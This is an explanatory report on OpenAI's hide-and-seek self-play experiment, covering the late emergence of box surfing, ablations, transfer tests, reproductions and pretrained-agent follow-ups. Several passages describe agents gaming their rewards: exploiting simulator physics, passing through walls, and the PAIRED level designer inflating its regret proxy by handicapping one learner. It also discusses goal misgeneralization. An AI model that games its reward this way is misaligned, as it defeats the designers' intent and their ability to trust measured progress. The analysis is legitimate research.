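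$$B_{\text{simple}}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

Here $G$ is the true gradient and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance between individual training examples. When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, each update is mostly noise. McCandlish and colleagues expected the noise scale to be larger when rewards are sparse or long delayed, as in surfing. They also found that the largest useful batch typically grows tenfold or more during training. A skill learned late may therefore need larger batches than one learned early.

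But their theory doesn't predict that small batches need more games. If the learning rate suits the batch size, the errors cancel out over many updates, and the agent needs more updates but no more data. The theory also covers only the best next step from the network's current parameters, so it is little help in predicting whether the agent will happen to find a different strategy.

Learning from rare successes is also slow because reinforcement-learning agents generate their own training data. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a toy problem where an agent chooses between two actions and only one is right. If $J$ is the probability of choosing the right one, the learning signal is proportional to $J(1-J)$. This is 0.25 at a success rate of one in two, but about 0.001, or 250 times weaker, at one in 1,000. If a teacher told the agent the right answer each time,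 the signal would be proportional to $1-J$, so it would be strongest when the agent was doing worst.

The toy problem actually has two such tasks, which share part of the network. Once the agent has mastered one of them, its progress on the other follows

$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=2J^2(1-J)^2$$

If the success rate starts at a small value $J_0$, the time to reach a decent success rate is roughly proportional to $1/J_0$, so a skill that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to learn. For most of that time performance barely changes, and then it rises quickly. The same pattern appears in larger systems. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a navigation task in which policies stayed the same for long periods and then changed abruptly when training found a better strategy.

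Schaul and colleagues also show that tasks that share a network can interfere with each other, so that the agent learns them one at a time. With eight tasks, each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the previous one. Hide-and-seek doesn't follow this pattern, since ramp defense took only 10 million games after ramp use had taken 75 million. Interference between the hiders' and seekers' skills doesn't seem to have been the main problem either, because agents needed more games to get through the stages when Baker and colleagues gave each one its own network. This isn't a clean test, though, because each network also had less data to learn from.

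Learning can be slow even when the algorithm knows the exact gradient and doesn't have to explore. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the policy started with a 5% probability on the best action and 1% on the second best, it was close to optimal after 100 updates. When it started with 1% on the best and 5% on the second best, it drifted toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to escape. Seekers may have had the same trouble if some mediocre response to locked ramps, such as waiting near a fort for a hider to make a mistake, was easier to reinforce than surfing.

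PPO's clipping is a less likely explanation, because it still lets an action's probability grow by a fifth in every round. With an average of four agents per game, the 270 million games provided about 400,000 full batches of new play. If most of the resulting updates had consistently made surfing more likely, it would have become dominant almost immediately.

### What happened when OpenAI changed the setup

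OpenAI ran several ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see how much it matters. Most measured progress only as far as ramp defense, so they show what agents needed to get through the first four stages and are only indirectly relevant to box surfing.

In the batch-size test, agents trained with batches of 32,000 chunks needed about as many games to reach ramp defense as agents trained with larger batches, but took much longer in real time. Agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 chunks never reached ramp defense in the number of games OpenAI allotted.

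This result doesn't fit McCandlish and colleagues' theory, which predicts that the small batches should have needed no more games than the large ones. The learning rate of 0.0003 may have been too high for the small batches. If OpenAI used the same rate for every batch size, the agents with small batches made many more updates over the same number of games, and each update was about as large but much noisier. Or the agents may have kept losing rare skills between successes. Both explanations would count as a signal problem.

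Box surfing takes more steps than ramp defense and appeared later, so it was probably at least as sensitive to batch size. The Dota 2 project found some evidence that larger batches matter more as training goes on. Larger batches sped up training to a higher skill level more than training to a lower one, although the agents reached both levels early in the full run.

The value-function test suggests that a weak learning signal also contributed to the delay. Given the same amount of compute, agents whose value function received only their own observations never got past ramp use. A seeker dragging a box toward a locked ramp also depends on good predictions, because its reward comes much later. Without information about the hiders inside the fort, the value function is less able to estimate whether the box has brought the seeker closer to finding them.

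Larger networks also learned from fewer games. VentureBeat reports that going from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters cut the number needed by a factor of 2.2. Baker and colleagues found that some details of the game strongly affected how much play the agents needed, including the minimum number of elongated boxes and whether teammates shared their locks.

Only the tests in which OpenAI varied how much it randomized the game bear directly on surfing, because they included all the stages.

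| Change to the standard game | Stages reached | Did surfing appear? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Yes |
| One agent on each side | 6 | Yes |
| Seven boxes of fixed shapes in every game | 6 | Yes |
| No walls | 4 | No |
| No walls and one agent on each side | 2 | No |

Box surfing didn't depend on teamwork, since it appeared with a single seeker. It also didn't depend on varying the number and shapes of the boxes.

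Removing the walls made the biggest difference, most likely because it weakened the incentives that lead to surfing. Without walls, hiders have to build their forts entirely out of boxes, which takes longer and leaves fewer loose boxes for a seeker to ride. A lone hider may do better carrying a box as a shield. If hiders don't build forts, seekers have no reason to learn to use ramps, hiders have no reason to lock the ramps, and surfing never becomes useful.

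But the missing walls also made the arenas less varied, so exploration may have played a part. The agents that stopped at the fourth stage might have gone further with more training, since box surfing appeared 270 million games after ramp defense in the standard game.

None of these tests measures how much of the 270 million games was due to exploration and how much to signal. Researchers could test this by starting some games with a seeker already standing on a box next to a locked ramp. The difficulty was mostly in getting onto the box if surfing then appeared within a few million games, but in learning from success if it still took hundreds of millions. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a study of language models, suggests that the two are closely linked. According to the paper, whether training picks up a new action depends on how many groups of attempts are likely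 to include a success with it, and near the threshold the result depends on luck.

### Trapping the seekers in the food game

In the variant of hide-and-seek where hiders guard food, they also took a long time to learn to wall in the frozen seekers. A trapped seeker can't reach the food, so the hiders no longer need to protect it. Like box surfing, trapping the seekers takes several steps, and a half-finished trap is of little use.

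Hiders learned to do this after about 70 billion samples. If a sample is one timestep of a game, this is similar to the 91 billion timesteps the main run took to reach surfing. If each agent's timestep is a separate sample, the hiders found the trap after far fewer games.

Baker and colleagues also changed a single penalty in the food game's reward. Depending on the change, hiders discovered the trap in about half the time or took about twice as long. The physics and the available actions stayed the same, so a modest change in incentive was enough to make a fourfold difference in discovery time.

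When box surfing appeared probably depended on the rewards, the batch size, the network and the layout of the arena. It took 380 million games with one particular combination of these. OpenAI might have seen it after 200 million games with slightly different settings, or stopped the run before it appeared.

### Would curiosity have worked better than competition?

If too little exploration was part of the problem, rewarding agents for exploring could help. OpenAI tried this in the same simulated world, without a hide-and-seek reward or opponents.

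One method was count-based exploration, which counts an agent's visits to each state and gives it more reward for reaching rarely visited ones. The results depended on how a state was defined. In the simplest version, a state was only the boxes' positions on the floor, so an agent could earn reward only by moving boxes to new places. In another version, the state included everything the hide-and-seek agents observe.

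Baker and colleagues also tested random network distillation (RND), which doesn't need explicit counts. RND trains one network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The agent's reward is the prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar situations.

The curious agents moved objects, but OpenAI describes the movement as "seemingly undirected", and these agents didn't build shelters as the hide-and-seek agents did. As the state included more information, their interactions with the objects became less meaningful. This makes sense because an agent that observes its own position and speed can find endless new states just by moving around. The simplest version avoided this only because the designers had decided in advance that boxes were what mattered. Osband and colleagues make a similar criticism of count-based methods, which they say work well only when the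 method's measure of novelty fits the task.

Competition made some arrangements of boxes more rewarding than others for the hide-and-seek agents. An agent rewarded for novelty stops getting reward for closed forts once they are familiar, but a hider keeps getting reward for building them. The forts also give the seekers a specific problem to solve.

The comparison doesn't show whether curiosity would have made surfing appear earlier in a competitive game. A seeker with a small bonus for unfamiliar situations might have climbed onto boxes more often and then learned from its ordinary reward which climbs were useful. But the bonus might also have distracted it from searching for hiders. Testing this would require adding the bonus to hide-and-seek, which OpenAI's curious agents didn't play.

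## How different were the late agents from the early ones?

The agents began by moving at random. By the end, the hiders were trying to lock every loose object before the seekers could move. Several kinds of change could explain this difference. Late agents might have chosen different actions from early ones in almost every situation, or only in a few. They might have gained skills they could use elsewhere, or routines that worked only in this game. They might even have developed new aims. Baker and colleagues collected plenty of evidence about the agents' actions and some about their skills, but none about their aims.

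### Why reward and ratings miss new strategies

Reward in a competitive game depends on the opponent as much as on the agent, which is why the hiders' reward could fall while they were learning surf defense. In *AutoDIME*, Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022) trained agents in a larger version of the quadrant environment and saw the hiders' reward rise and fall repeatedly as each side countered the other. Agents can therefore earn the same reward at several points in training, using a different strategy each time.

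Ratings solve part of this problem by comparing new agents with old ones. The best-known system, Elo, comes from chess. It gives each player a number $R$ and predicts the result of a match from the difference:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

If the latest agents keep beating saved copies of earlier ones, their rating rises even while their reward against each other stays flat. But OpenAI points out that a higher rating doesn't distinguish a new adaptation from better execution of an old one. A seeker might gain 100 points by learning to surf or by fetching ramps more quickly. The ratings also have no natural zero because, as *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes, adding the same amount to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged.

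A single rating can also mispredict results. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo ratings that fit the first two results put A about 49 points ahead of C, which predicts that A wins only 57% of their games. In rock-paper-scissors, players who always choose rock, paper or scissors all get the same rating, so the ratings can't predict who wins. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) traces such failures to the cyclic part of the results, which Elo averages out. This is a concern in hide-and-seek because each new strategy counters a particular older one and may do less well against others.

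### Where did the actions change?

The movement and locking statistics track the agents' behavior more closely, but they barely changed when the agents began box surfing, so a completely new strategy can produce only a small change in them.

The statistics can also change when the agents have learned nothing new. A team of two hiders locks only 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and a team of three only 36% more, so each hider locks about 37% fewer boxes in a pair and about 55% fewer in a trio. One trained network controls all of these hiders, so the difference comes entirely from their circumstances. A fair comparison of early and late agents has to put both in the same arenas, with the same number of teammates and the same opponents.

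A more direct measure would compare the two policies' action probabilities in the same situations. Baker and colleagues didn't publish such a comparison. But Kanitscheider, who worked on the original experiment, and Edwards write that when a new skill emerges in hide-and-seek, the value function's predictions change quickly in most situations, while the action probabilities often change substantially only at key decision points, such as when an agent picks up a ramp. They call this observation anecdotal.

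Their main experiment is consistent with new skills changing the agents' actions in only some situations. They trained a second network, the teacher, to choose where boxes and ramps started, and rewarded it for finding arenas where the agents still had something to learn. One version of the teacher looked for arenas where two value functions disagreed, and another for arenas where the policy disagreed with a network trained to copy it. Agents reached ramp defense in 89% of runs with the value-based teacher, but in only 36% with the policy-based one and 25% with no teacher. If new skills had changed actions everywhere, the policy-based teacher should have found more disagreement to guide it.

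An average over a whole game can hide changes at a few decision points. Suppose an early policy grabs an object 5% of the time at five particular timesteps and a late policy grabs it 95% of the time, while the two agree at the other 235. KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, averages about 0.055 per timestep. The average would be about the same if the late policy grabbed 50% of the time at every timestep and the early one 34%. The late agent may have a new strategy in the first case and may just be grabbing more often in the second.

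The result also depends on which situations the comparison includes. Early seekers hardly ever stand on a box next to a locked ramp, so a comparison based on their games would miss almost all surfing. A comparison based on late games would include surfing, but it would also test the early policy in situations it had never trained on.

### Small updates, large total change

PPO's clipping constrains only the divergence between consecutive policies, according to *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), so small changes can still add up to a large difference. The hide-and-seek agents went through roughly 690,000 full batches of new play before surf defense appeared. If an action's probability had grown by 0.001% per batch, it would have risen nearly a thousandfold, for example from one in 2,000 to almost one in two. Real updates partly cancel out, so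 this calculation shows only how much change the method allows.

Even a single update can move an action's probability past the 20% limit, because the clipped objective doesn't pull it back. Other examples in the batch change the same network weights and can push the probability further. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that a policy can end up arbitrarily far outside the range.

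The weights can also change without much effect on behavior, so the distance between two agents' weights is a poor measure of how differently they behave. In the navigation task from *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, the estimated complexity of the network kept falling during the final stage, although the agent's policy and reward had almost stopped changing.

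### Could the agents use their skills elsewhere?

To test whether the agents had learned anything reusable, Baker and colleagues gave the trained networks five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these networks with others trained by count-based exploration and with networks that started from random weights. In four tasks, the agents trained further with a reward for the new task. In the fifth, object counting, the researchers froze the network and trained only a classifier that read its memory.

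| Test | Task | Result of starting from hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right behind a wall, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
| Lock and return | Find a box in an arena with six rooms, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes, using ramps to get between rooms without doors | Slightly better than both alternatives |
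| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a fixed cylinder | Same final reward as random weights, but slightly slower learning |

The shelter result is the most surprising, since hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. The benefit disappeared when they had to enclose a cylinder instead of themselves.

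Baker and colleagues also ran the tests with networks saved at each of the six stages. If the agents had been building up general skills, later networks should have done better. They did in lock and return, where networks from the surf-defense stage scored 20% higher than networks from the running-and-chasing stage. This makes sense because surf defense involves moving around the arena and locking one object after another.

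On the two building tasks, networks from the running-and-chasing stage did about as well as later ones, even though those agents had not yet learned to use tools. In object counting, the earliest networks did best, and later training erased whatever had helped them.

These results show how easily further training could adapt a network to a new task, which is only one measure of skill. A late hider is clearly better than an early one at building a fort in hide-and-seek, but there was little evidence in the tests that it had learned to build in general.

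### Why did later stages help so little?

Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were hard to reuse because they were entangled. OpenAI writes that the agents had a "latent skill" for moving objects precisely but couldn't use it in other contexts after a little training. The network may have learned to move boxes only as part of hiding, with seekers frozen nearby and an existing wall to build against, rather than learning a separate routine for putting a box in a chosen place. By contrast, the pretrained agents that play hide-and-seek in *AgentGarten* (2026) keep each lesson in its own text file, so a later agent can pick the one it needs.

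Baker and colleagues also suggest that where hide-and-seek training did help, the agents were reusing what they had learned about perceiving the world rather than their building skills. Agents learn to recognize walls and objects and steer around them while running and chasing. If these skills were most of what transferred, that would explain why the earliest networks did about as well as the later ones on the building tasks.

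The late networks may also have become worse at learning, a problem called loss of plasticity. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) found it in PPO agents playing Atari games and controlling simulated bodies in MuJoCo. As training went on, the networks' internal features became less varied and the networks less able to fit new targets, despite PPO's limit on each update.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, link the problem to policies that have become too certain. They studied agents that draw each action from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the agent tries fewer alternatives, the typical gradient grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma$, and the objective's sharpest curvature grows roughly as $1/\sigma^2$. Halving $\sigma$ can therefore quadruple this curvature, so updates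 that were once safe may become unstable.

The formulas don't apply directly to hide-and-seek, where agents choose from a fixed set of force levels. But a late hider that almost always uses a box the same way could have similar trouble discovering a different use for it. Loss of plasticity can't be the whole explanation, because late networks did better at lock and return. Grieco and colleagues also say there is still no consensus on what causes plasticity loss. A simple check would be to repeat the transfer tests with a larger entropy bonus and see whether the late networks catch up or pull ahead.

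Object counting needs a different explanation, because the network didn't have to learn anything new in that test. Perhaps the early agents kept track of things that moved out of sight, and later strategies made this less useful. For example, a hider in a closed fort has little reason to remember who went behind which wall.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Hide and Seek*, found that better play can accompany poorer internal features. They trained hiders to escape a seeker that followed fixed rules, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a hider's network whether the seeker could see the hider. For one type of hider, the classifier was right 94.9% of the time. When this type was allowed to run faster, it escaped in 33% of games instead of 19%, but the classifier's accuracy dropped to 63.2%, barely above the 60% for an untrained network. A fast hider can apparently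 do well without detecting whether the seeker can see it.

Chen and colleagues compared separately trained agents, though, rather than following one agent as it lost a feature. Surf defense also seems to require remembering which boxes are still loose, so hide-and-seek agents may still have needed to keep track of objects.

### Did the agents' aims change?

The reward rule stayed the same throughout the run, but an agent's aim can differ from its reward. The late agents may therefore have had a different aim from the early ones, rather than just better ways to achieve the same aim. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes an agent's ability to act competently in a new situation from the goal it uses that ability for. If two goals lead to similar behavior in training, the agent may learn the wrong one, and the difference may appear only when its surroundings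 change.

The navigation task in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* shows that what an agent seeks can change while its reward stays fixed. A simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is in the top left corner more often than anywhere else. At first, the mouse moves up or left at random. Later, it heads for the top left corner and passes through the cheese if it can do so on the way. In the last stage, it goes straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese is.

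Something similar could have happened in hide-and-seek. In the standard game, staying out of sight, being enclosed and having every object locked usually go together, so a hider from late in training could be pursuing any of the three. The transfer tests don't show which, because they either trained the agents on a new reward or tested a frozen network on counting.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, describe what might be a proper test. They used PPO to train maze agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them further with a different target. They then put each agent, with no more training, in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects 100 times each, including colors and shapes the agents had never seen.

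The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. After training on a second target, the agents still favored features of the first, even when the second target didn't share them. So later training may add to an agent's early aims without fully replacing them, even after the reward has changed.

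For hide-and-seek, researchers could put hiders from different stages of training in an arena with no seekers, or in one where building a fort would make them easier to see. A hider whose goal is to stay out of sight should leave the boxes alone in the second arena. If late hiders built forts there anyway, they might have come to seek enclosure, or they might be repeating a habit. Blocking their usual way of building would help distinguish these explanations, since an agent that seeks enclosure should try another way to get it.

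Any such test would also have to account for the same network playing both sides. It acts to avoid being seen when given a hider's observations and to find the hiders when given a seeker's, so even at one point in training it has no single aim across both roles.

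## Have other teams reproduced the stages?

Other researchers have reproduced the first four stages of hide-and-seek, but no team outside OpenAI appears to have reported box surfing or the defense against it. One reproduction used the full game but followed the agents only as far as ramp defense. The others changed the game in ways that made surfing impossible or unnecessary.

### The full game on thousands of processor cores

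Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, came closest to repeating the original experiment. They wanted a hard problem to test their system for spreading reinforcement learning over many machines, so they trained agents on the full game with OpenAI's environment settings, network design and PPO settings. Their agents went through the first four stages in the same order, ending with ramp defense.

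Mei and colleagues measured how long the agents took to reach ramp defense. Their system was up to three times as fast as OpenAI's when the policy ran on ordinary processors, and up to five times as fast on graphics processors (GPUs). They could compare only with OpenAI's published times, because OpenAI had not released its training system or said how much hardware it used. Some of the speedup may therefore come from extra hardware.

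The agents also needed less play than OpenAI had reported, even with the same algorithm and settings. Mei and colleagues think this is because their system had less network delay and less out-of-date data. In a large system, the policy playing a game is often slightly older than the one being trained, so the training data doesn't quite match the current policy's behavior. If their explanation is right, the number of games before each stage depends partly on engineering, as well as on the game and the algorithm.

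The team's smallest batch was 320,000 timesteps, the same size as the smallest batch with which OpenAI's agents reached ramp defense. The team also tried to train hide-and-seek agents with existing public systems, but none could handle training on this scale. That may be one reason so few teams have repeated the experiment.

They then doubled the size of the play area without making the games longer, so hiders had to search more space in the same preparation time. With the same hardware, agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp defense. Doubling the hardware to more than 15,000 CPU cores and 32 training GPUs cut that time in half when the policy ran on CPUs, but made little difference when it ran on GPUs.

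Mei and colleagues write that Baker and colleagues discovered four stages, but the original paper describes six. The mistake is strange because Yi Wu is an author of both papers. It suggests that Mei's team treated ramp defense as the final stage and had no reason to look for later ones.

Mei and colleagues probably had the means to check for box surfing. OpenAI's agents took about 34 hours to reach ramp defense and four days to reach box surfing. At five times the speed, these stages would take about 7 hours and 20 hours. But Mei and colleagues don't report training agents that far, so their results aren't evidence against box surfing.

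### A smaller arena with one box

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, which Wu also co-wrote, stops at ramp defense too, but with a better reason. It uses a small version of the quadrant environment, with only one box, one ramp and one door. Games last 80 timesteps instead of 240, and every agent can observe the whole arena. Agents can lock the box and also the ramp, which they couldn't lock in OpenAI's quadrant.

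The researchers wanted to reduce the amount of play needed to learn a competitive game. Their method stores situations that agents have already reached and starts new games from some of them, so the agents don't have to start from the beginning every time. They illustrate the benefit with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player gets a reward only for winning every round. If that player chooses at random, it wins ten rounds in a row about once in 59,000 attempts. If it practices the last round first, then the last two, and so on, the amount of play needed grows only in proportion to the number of rounds.

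In hide-and-seek, the method chooses a stored situation $s$ with probability proportional to

$$w(s)=\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_i\left[\tilde V_i^{\text{new}}(s)-\tilde V_i^{\text{old}}(s)\right]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}_i\left[\tilde V_i(s)\right]$$

Here $\tilde V_i(s)$ is the reward that value function $i$ predicts from situation $s$, with the signs adjusted so that predictions for the two sides are comparable. The first term is large when the predictions have recently changed, and the second is large when the value functions disagree. Both are signs that the agents still have something to learn in that situation. The method starts 70% of games from stored situations and the rest in the usual way.

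The agents reached all four stages with half as much play as agents trained by ordinary self-play with a multi-agent version of PPO. During fort building, for example, the method often started games with the hiders already inside the room, where they could easily learn to block the door with the box.

The researchers treat ramp defense as the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. They stop counting once the hiders' average reward reaches 40. This is reasonable because the hiders have locked the only box in the doorway, so the seeker has nothing to surf on.

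The method could still help test whether getting onto a box was the main obstacle to surfing in the full game. If a seeker climbed onto a loose box by accident, the method could save that moment and start many later games from it. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### Flying agents in Unity

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, changed the game much more. They built it in Unity, a commercial game engine, and made the agents flying drones. They left out ramps because a drone could fly over a wall. Hiders make a room safe by dragging props into its doors and windows.

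Their rewards also gave the agents much more guidance than OpenAI's did. A hider earned 0.001 for every frame it stayed hidden and another reward for closing a door or window. A seeker earned 0.001 for every frame it saw a hider and 1 for crashing into one. The hiders also trained on four levels of increasing difficulty.

Hiders began to build shelters after about 2.3 million steps. Without the four levels, they were still only running away after 3.3 million. Kamal and colleagues also count flying through a window as "ramp use", but this is a different skill, since the seekers don't use a tool. Fort building is therefore the last stage their agents clearly reached.

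Kamal and colleagues write that their hiders learned to build shelters 22.7 million steps earlier than OpenAI's. They subtracted their 2.3 million steps from OpenAI's 25 million, but OpenAI's figure counts complete games. At 240 timesteps each, 25 million games are 6 billion timesteps, so the real gap is far larger than they state. The gap is weak evidence about their learning method, though, because their agents had easier lessons and a direct reward for closing doors.

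Kamal and colleagues' agents did find other exploits. Some seekers passed through walls after being hit at high speed, and some hiders wedged themselves into corners to avoid the penalty for colliding with a seeker. The team doesn't say when these behaviors appeared, but the hider training it describes lasted only about 18 million steps, compared with the roughly 91 billion timesteps OpenAI's agents took to learn to surf.

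### Why has nobody else reported box surfing?

The simplest explanation is that nobody has trained agents in the full game for long enough, or that anyone who did has not published the result. Ramp defense is a natural stopping point for a team testing a training system, and reaching box surfing takes several times as many games.

Another possibility is that other versions of the game don't allow surfing, which depends on OpenAI's rules for moving and grabbing. Designers of a new version might change either rule without realizing that it affects surfing.

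Surfing could also depend on particular training settings. It appeared in several variants of OpenAI's game, but those runs used the same simulator and much the same training setup. The two reproductions that reached ramp defense shared an author with the original paper, so even the first four stages have little fully independent confirmation.

The amount of computing required is becoming a weaker reason not to try reproducing the stages. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt hide-and-seek in Madrona, an engine that runs thousands of games at once on a single GPU. It simulates more than 1.9 million timesteps per second, fast enough to run 380 million games in about 13 hours, not counting the time needed to run and train the agents' network.

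Surfing may even be possible in Madrona. In the simplified code that Shacklett and colleagues print, a move action produces a force, and the engine adds it to the agent's velocity without checking whether the agent is on the ground. The full code may differ, and surfing would also require that agents can grab a box they are standing on.

Shacklett and colleagues present their version of hide-and-seek as a demonstration of simulation speed. *Madrona v0.1*, Shacklett's announcement of the engine's release, describes a 60-fold training speedup for a different game, Overcooked, and doesn't mention trained hide-and-seek agents.

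A useful reproduction would train agents for well over 400 million episodes of the full game, with OpenAI's rules for moving and grabbing. If several such runs never got past ramp defense, that would be good evidence that surfing is fragile.

### Pretrained agents with written notes

*AgentGarten*, published in October 2026 by researchers at MirroS and three Chinese universities, uses pretrained agents instead of starting from random weights. The agents run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had learned from a large body of data before it played its first game.

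The game has one hider and one seeker, who take turns. The hider goes first and prepares the arena. Each agent sees only first-person images, which a video model generates from the shapes in the simulated scene. It doesn't receive the coordinates of objects or see what its opponent sees. To act, it writes a short Python program that moves it or handles an object, then checks the result in new images.

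The agents learn by taking notes, while the model's weights stay the same. Each side has a playbook of short text files that each contain one lesson and sometimes code. The playbooks start empty. After every round of five games, each side reviews its programs and the images it saw, works out what went wrong and adds new lessons. Agents in the next round read these notes and decide which ones apply.

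By round 4, hiders were building shelters by moving panels to block entrances. By round 10, seekers were using ramps to cross walls. In one game, a seeker jumped from a ramp and fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

| | OpenAI's 2019 agents | Pretrained agents in *AgentGarten* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | GPT-6 Astra |
| Observations | Numerical data on objects and agents | First-person images |
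| Actions | Movement, grabbing and locking at every timestep | Short Python programs |
| What changes with experience | Network weights | Written notes |
| Players | One to three on each side, playing together | One hider, then one seeker |
| Shelter building | About 25 million games | By round 4, or at most 20 games |
| Ramp use | About 100 million games | By round 10, or at most 50 games |

The researchers reject using the ratio of the numbers in the last two rows to compare efficiency, because the experiments involve "fundamentally different learning paradigms". That ratio would make the pretrained agents more than a million times as efficient. OpenAI's agents had to discover how objects move and what they could do with them. GPT-6 Astra started with information about walls, ramps and hiding places, and mainly had to learn how to use them in this simulated world. The game counts also leave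 out the data used to pretrain the model.

The abstract, less carefully, describes a "substantial gain in learning efficiency" and compares 4 rounds with the millions that conventional reinforcement learning needed.

A ratio has other problems. OpenAI dated its stages by when a strategy became visible in statistics from a huge number of games, while the new figures come from one recorded run and don't include success rates. A strategy that a few agents have used may not be one that agents use reliably. The 2026 game is also simpler because the agents don't have to coordinate with teammates or respond to an opponent moving at the same time, although seeing only images makes it harder in one respect.

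It's also unclear how much the notes helped. The researchers don't report a comparison with agents that started every round with an empty playbook, and such agents might also have used a ramp within 50 games. In four other simulated worlds, results generally improved over four rounds. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge took 71 seconds in the first round and 41 in the last. But an agent driving a loader in a quarry scored 30, then 0, then 30, then 90.9 out of 100. Each round in these worlds was only one game, so some of the improvement could be luck.

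### How much of the delay came from starting from nothing?

The results suggest that OpenAI's agents spent most of their first 100 million games learning things that a pretrained model has already learned. The seeker that moved its ramp closer, for example, could identify the problem from one failed jump, while OpenAI's agents could improve only through small changes in the probabilities of their actions, averaged over many games.

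Besides having prior knowledge, the pretrained agents could reason about their mistakes, and a single program could replace a long series of separate movements. GPT-6 Astra's training data probably also included accounts of OpenAI's experiment, so the model may have learned from them that shelters and ramps work in this game. The paper prints the instructions for the four other worlds but not for hide-and-seek, so it's hard to check whether the agents received hints.

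The results provide much less evidence about box surfing. *AgentGarten*'s table of milestones includes neither ramp defense nor surfing. OpenAI's agents could already move boxes and climb ramps before the 270-million-game delay began, so learning these basics doesn't account for most of the delay.

Ordinary knowledge of the world might not help an agent discover surfing. People know that a ramp is good for climbing, but also that they can't drive a crate across the floor while standing on it. A pretrained agent might therefore never try surfing unless it had read about it or noticed that the simulated physics was unusual. Researchers could test this by putting pretrained agents in an arena with locked ramps and a loose box, in a simulator where surfing works.

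## What do other long self-play runs discover late, and what do they miss?

Other long self-play runs have also produced new strategies late in training. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that trained about eight times as long as the hide-and-seek agents, kept replacing its opening moves with better ones. But long self-play can leave serious weaknesses. KataGo, another Go program, became far stronger than any human and still lost to an encircling trick that amateurs can defend against.

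### AlphaGo Zero's corner patterns

DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero as a successor to AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself over 40 days. David Silver, who worked on both programs, described AlphaGo Zero's progress in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote.

According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered joseki during training, the standard corner sequences that human Go players had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favor of its own. Top human players now study the program's versions and use them in competition.

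According to Silver, self-play constantly tries variations and keeps whatever works, so millions of small discoveries can add up to an idea that is new to humans. The hide-and-seek agents learned in much the same way, but the new joseki were legitimate strategies because Go has no simulated physics to exploit and winning was what DeepMind wanted. Human experts also adopted the new joseki, which is good evidence that they were an improvement, but hide-and-seek has no comparable outside judges.

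Silver didn't say when each joseki appeared, so it's unclear whether any of them followed a long quiet period, as box surfing did. Long delays seem less likely for joseki, because a slightly better corner sequence can win slightly more games right away, while a seeker gains little from a surfing attempt unless it finishes.

### A level designer that favored one learner

The rule that links the agents' rewards can also make multi-agent training go wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from PAIRED, a method Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020 to give agents more varied training environments.

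PAIRED trains three agents. One designs levels, and the other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to complete them. The goal is to train the protagonist on levels that it finds hard but that are still possible. Ideally, the designer's reward would be the protagonist's regret, the difference between the best achievable reward on a level and the reward the protagonist got. The best achievable reward is usually unknown, so PAIRED uses the antagonist's reward instead:

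$$\text{regret}\approx R_{\text{antagonist}}-R_{\text{protagonist}}$$

The designer and the antagonist both get more reward when the antagonist's lead over the protagonist grows, and the protagonist gets more when it shrinks. The designer gains nothing from an impossible level, because both learners fail it.

Dennis and colleagues then tried PAIRED on a simulated robotics task. The designer could now change the resistance of a joint during an episode, while the agent was learning to move. The training failed. The designer appeared to distinguish between the two learners, and it applied stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist.

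For example, two learners might both score 50 under equal conditions. If the designer holds the protagonist to 10 and helps the antagonist reach 80, the measured regret rises from 0 to 70, although neither learner's skill at the task has changed.

Dharna and colleagues never fully worked out how the designer told the two learners apart. They suggest that the learners may have started moving differently, so the designer could predict from the robot's current state which one it was facing. The antagonist may also have made this easier by returning to states the designer recognized.

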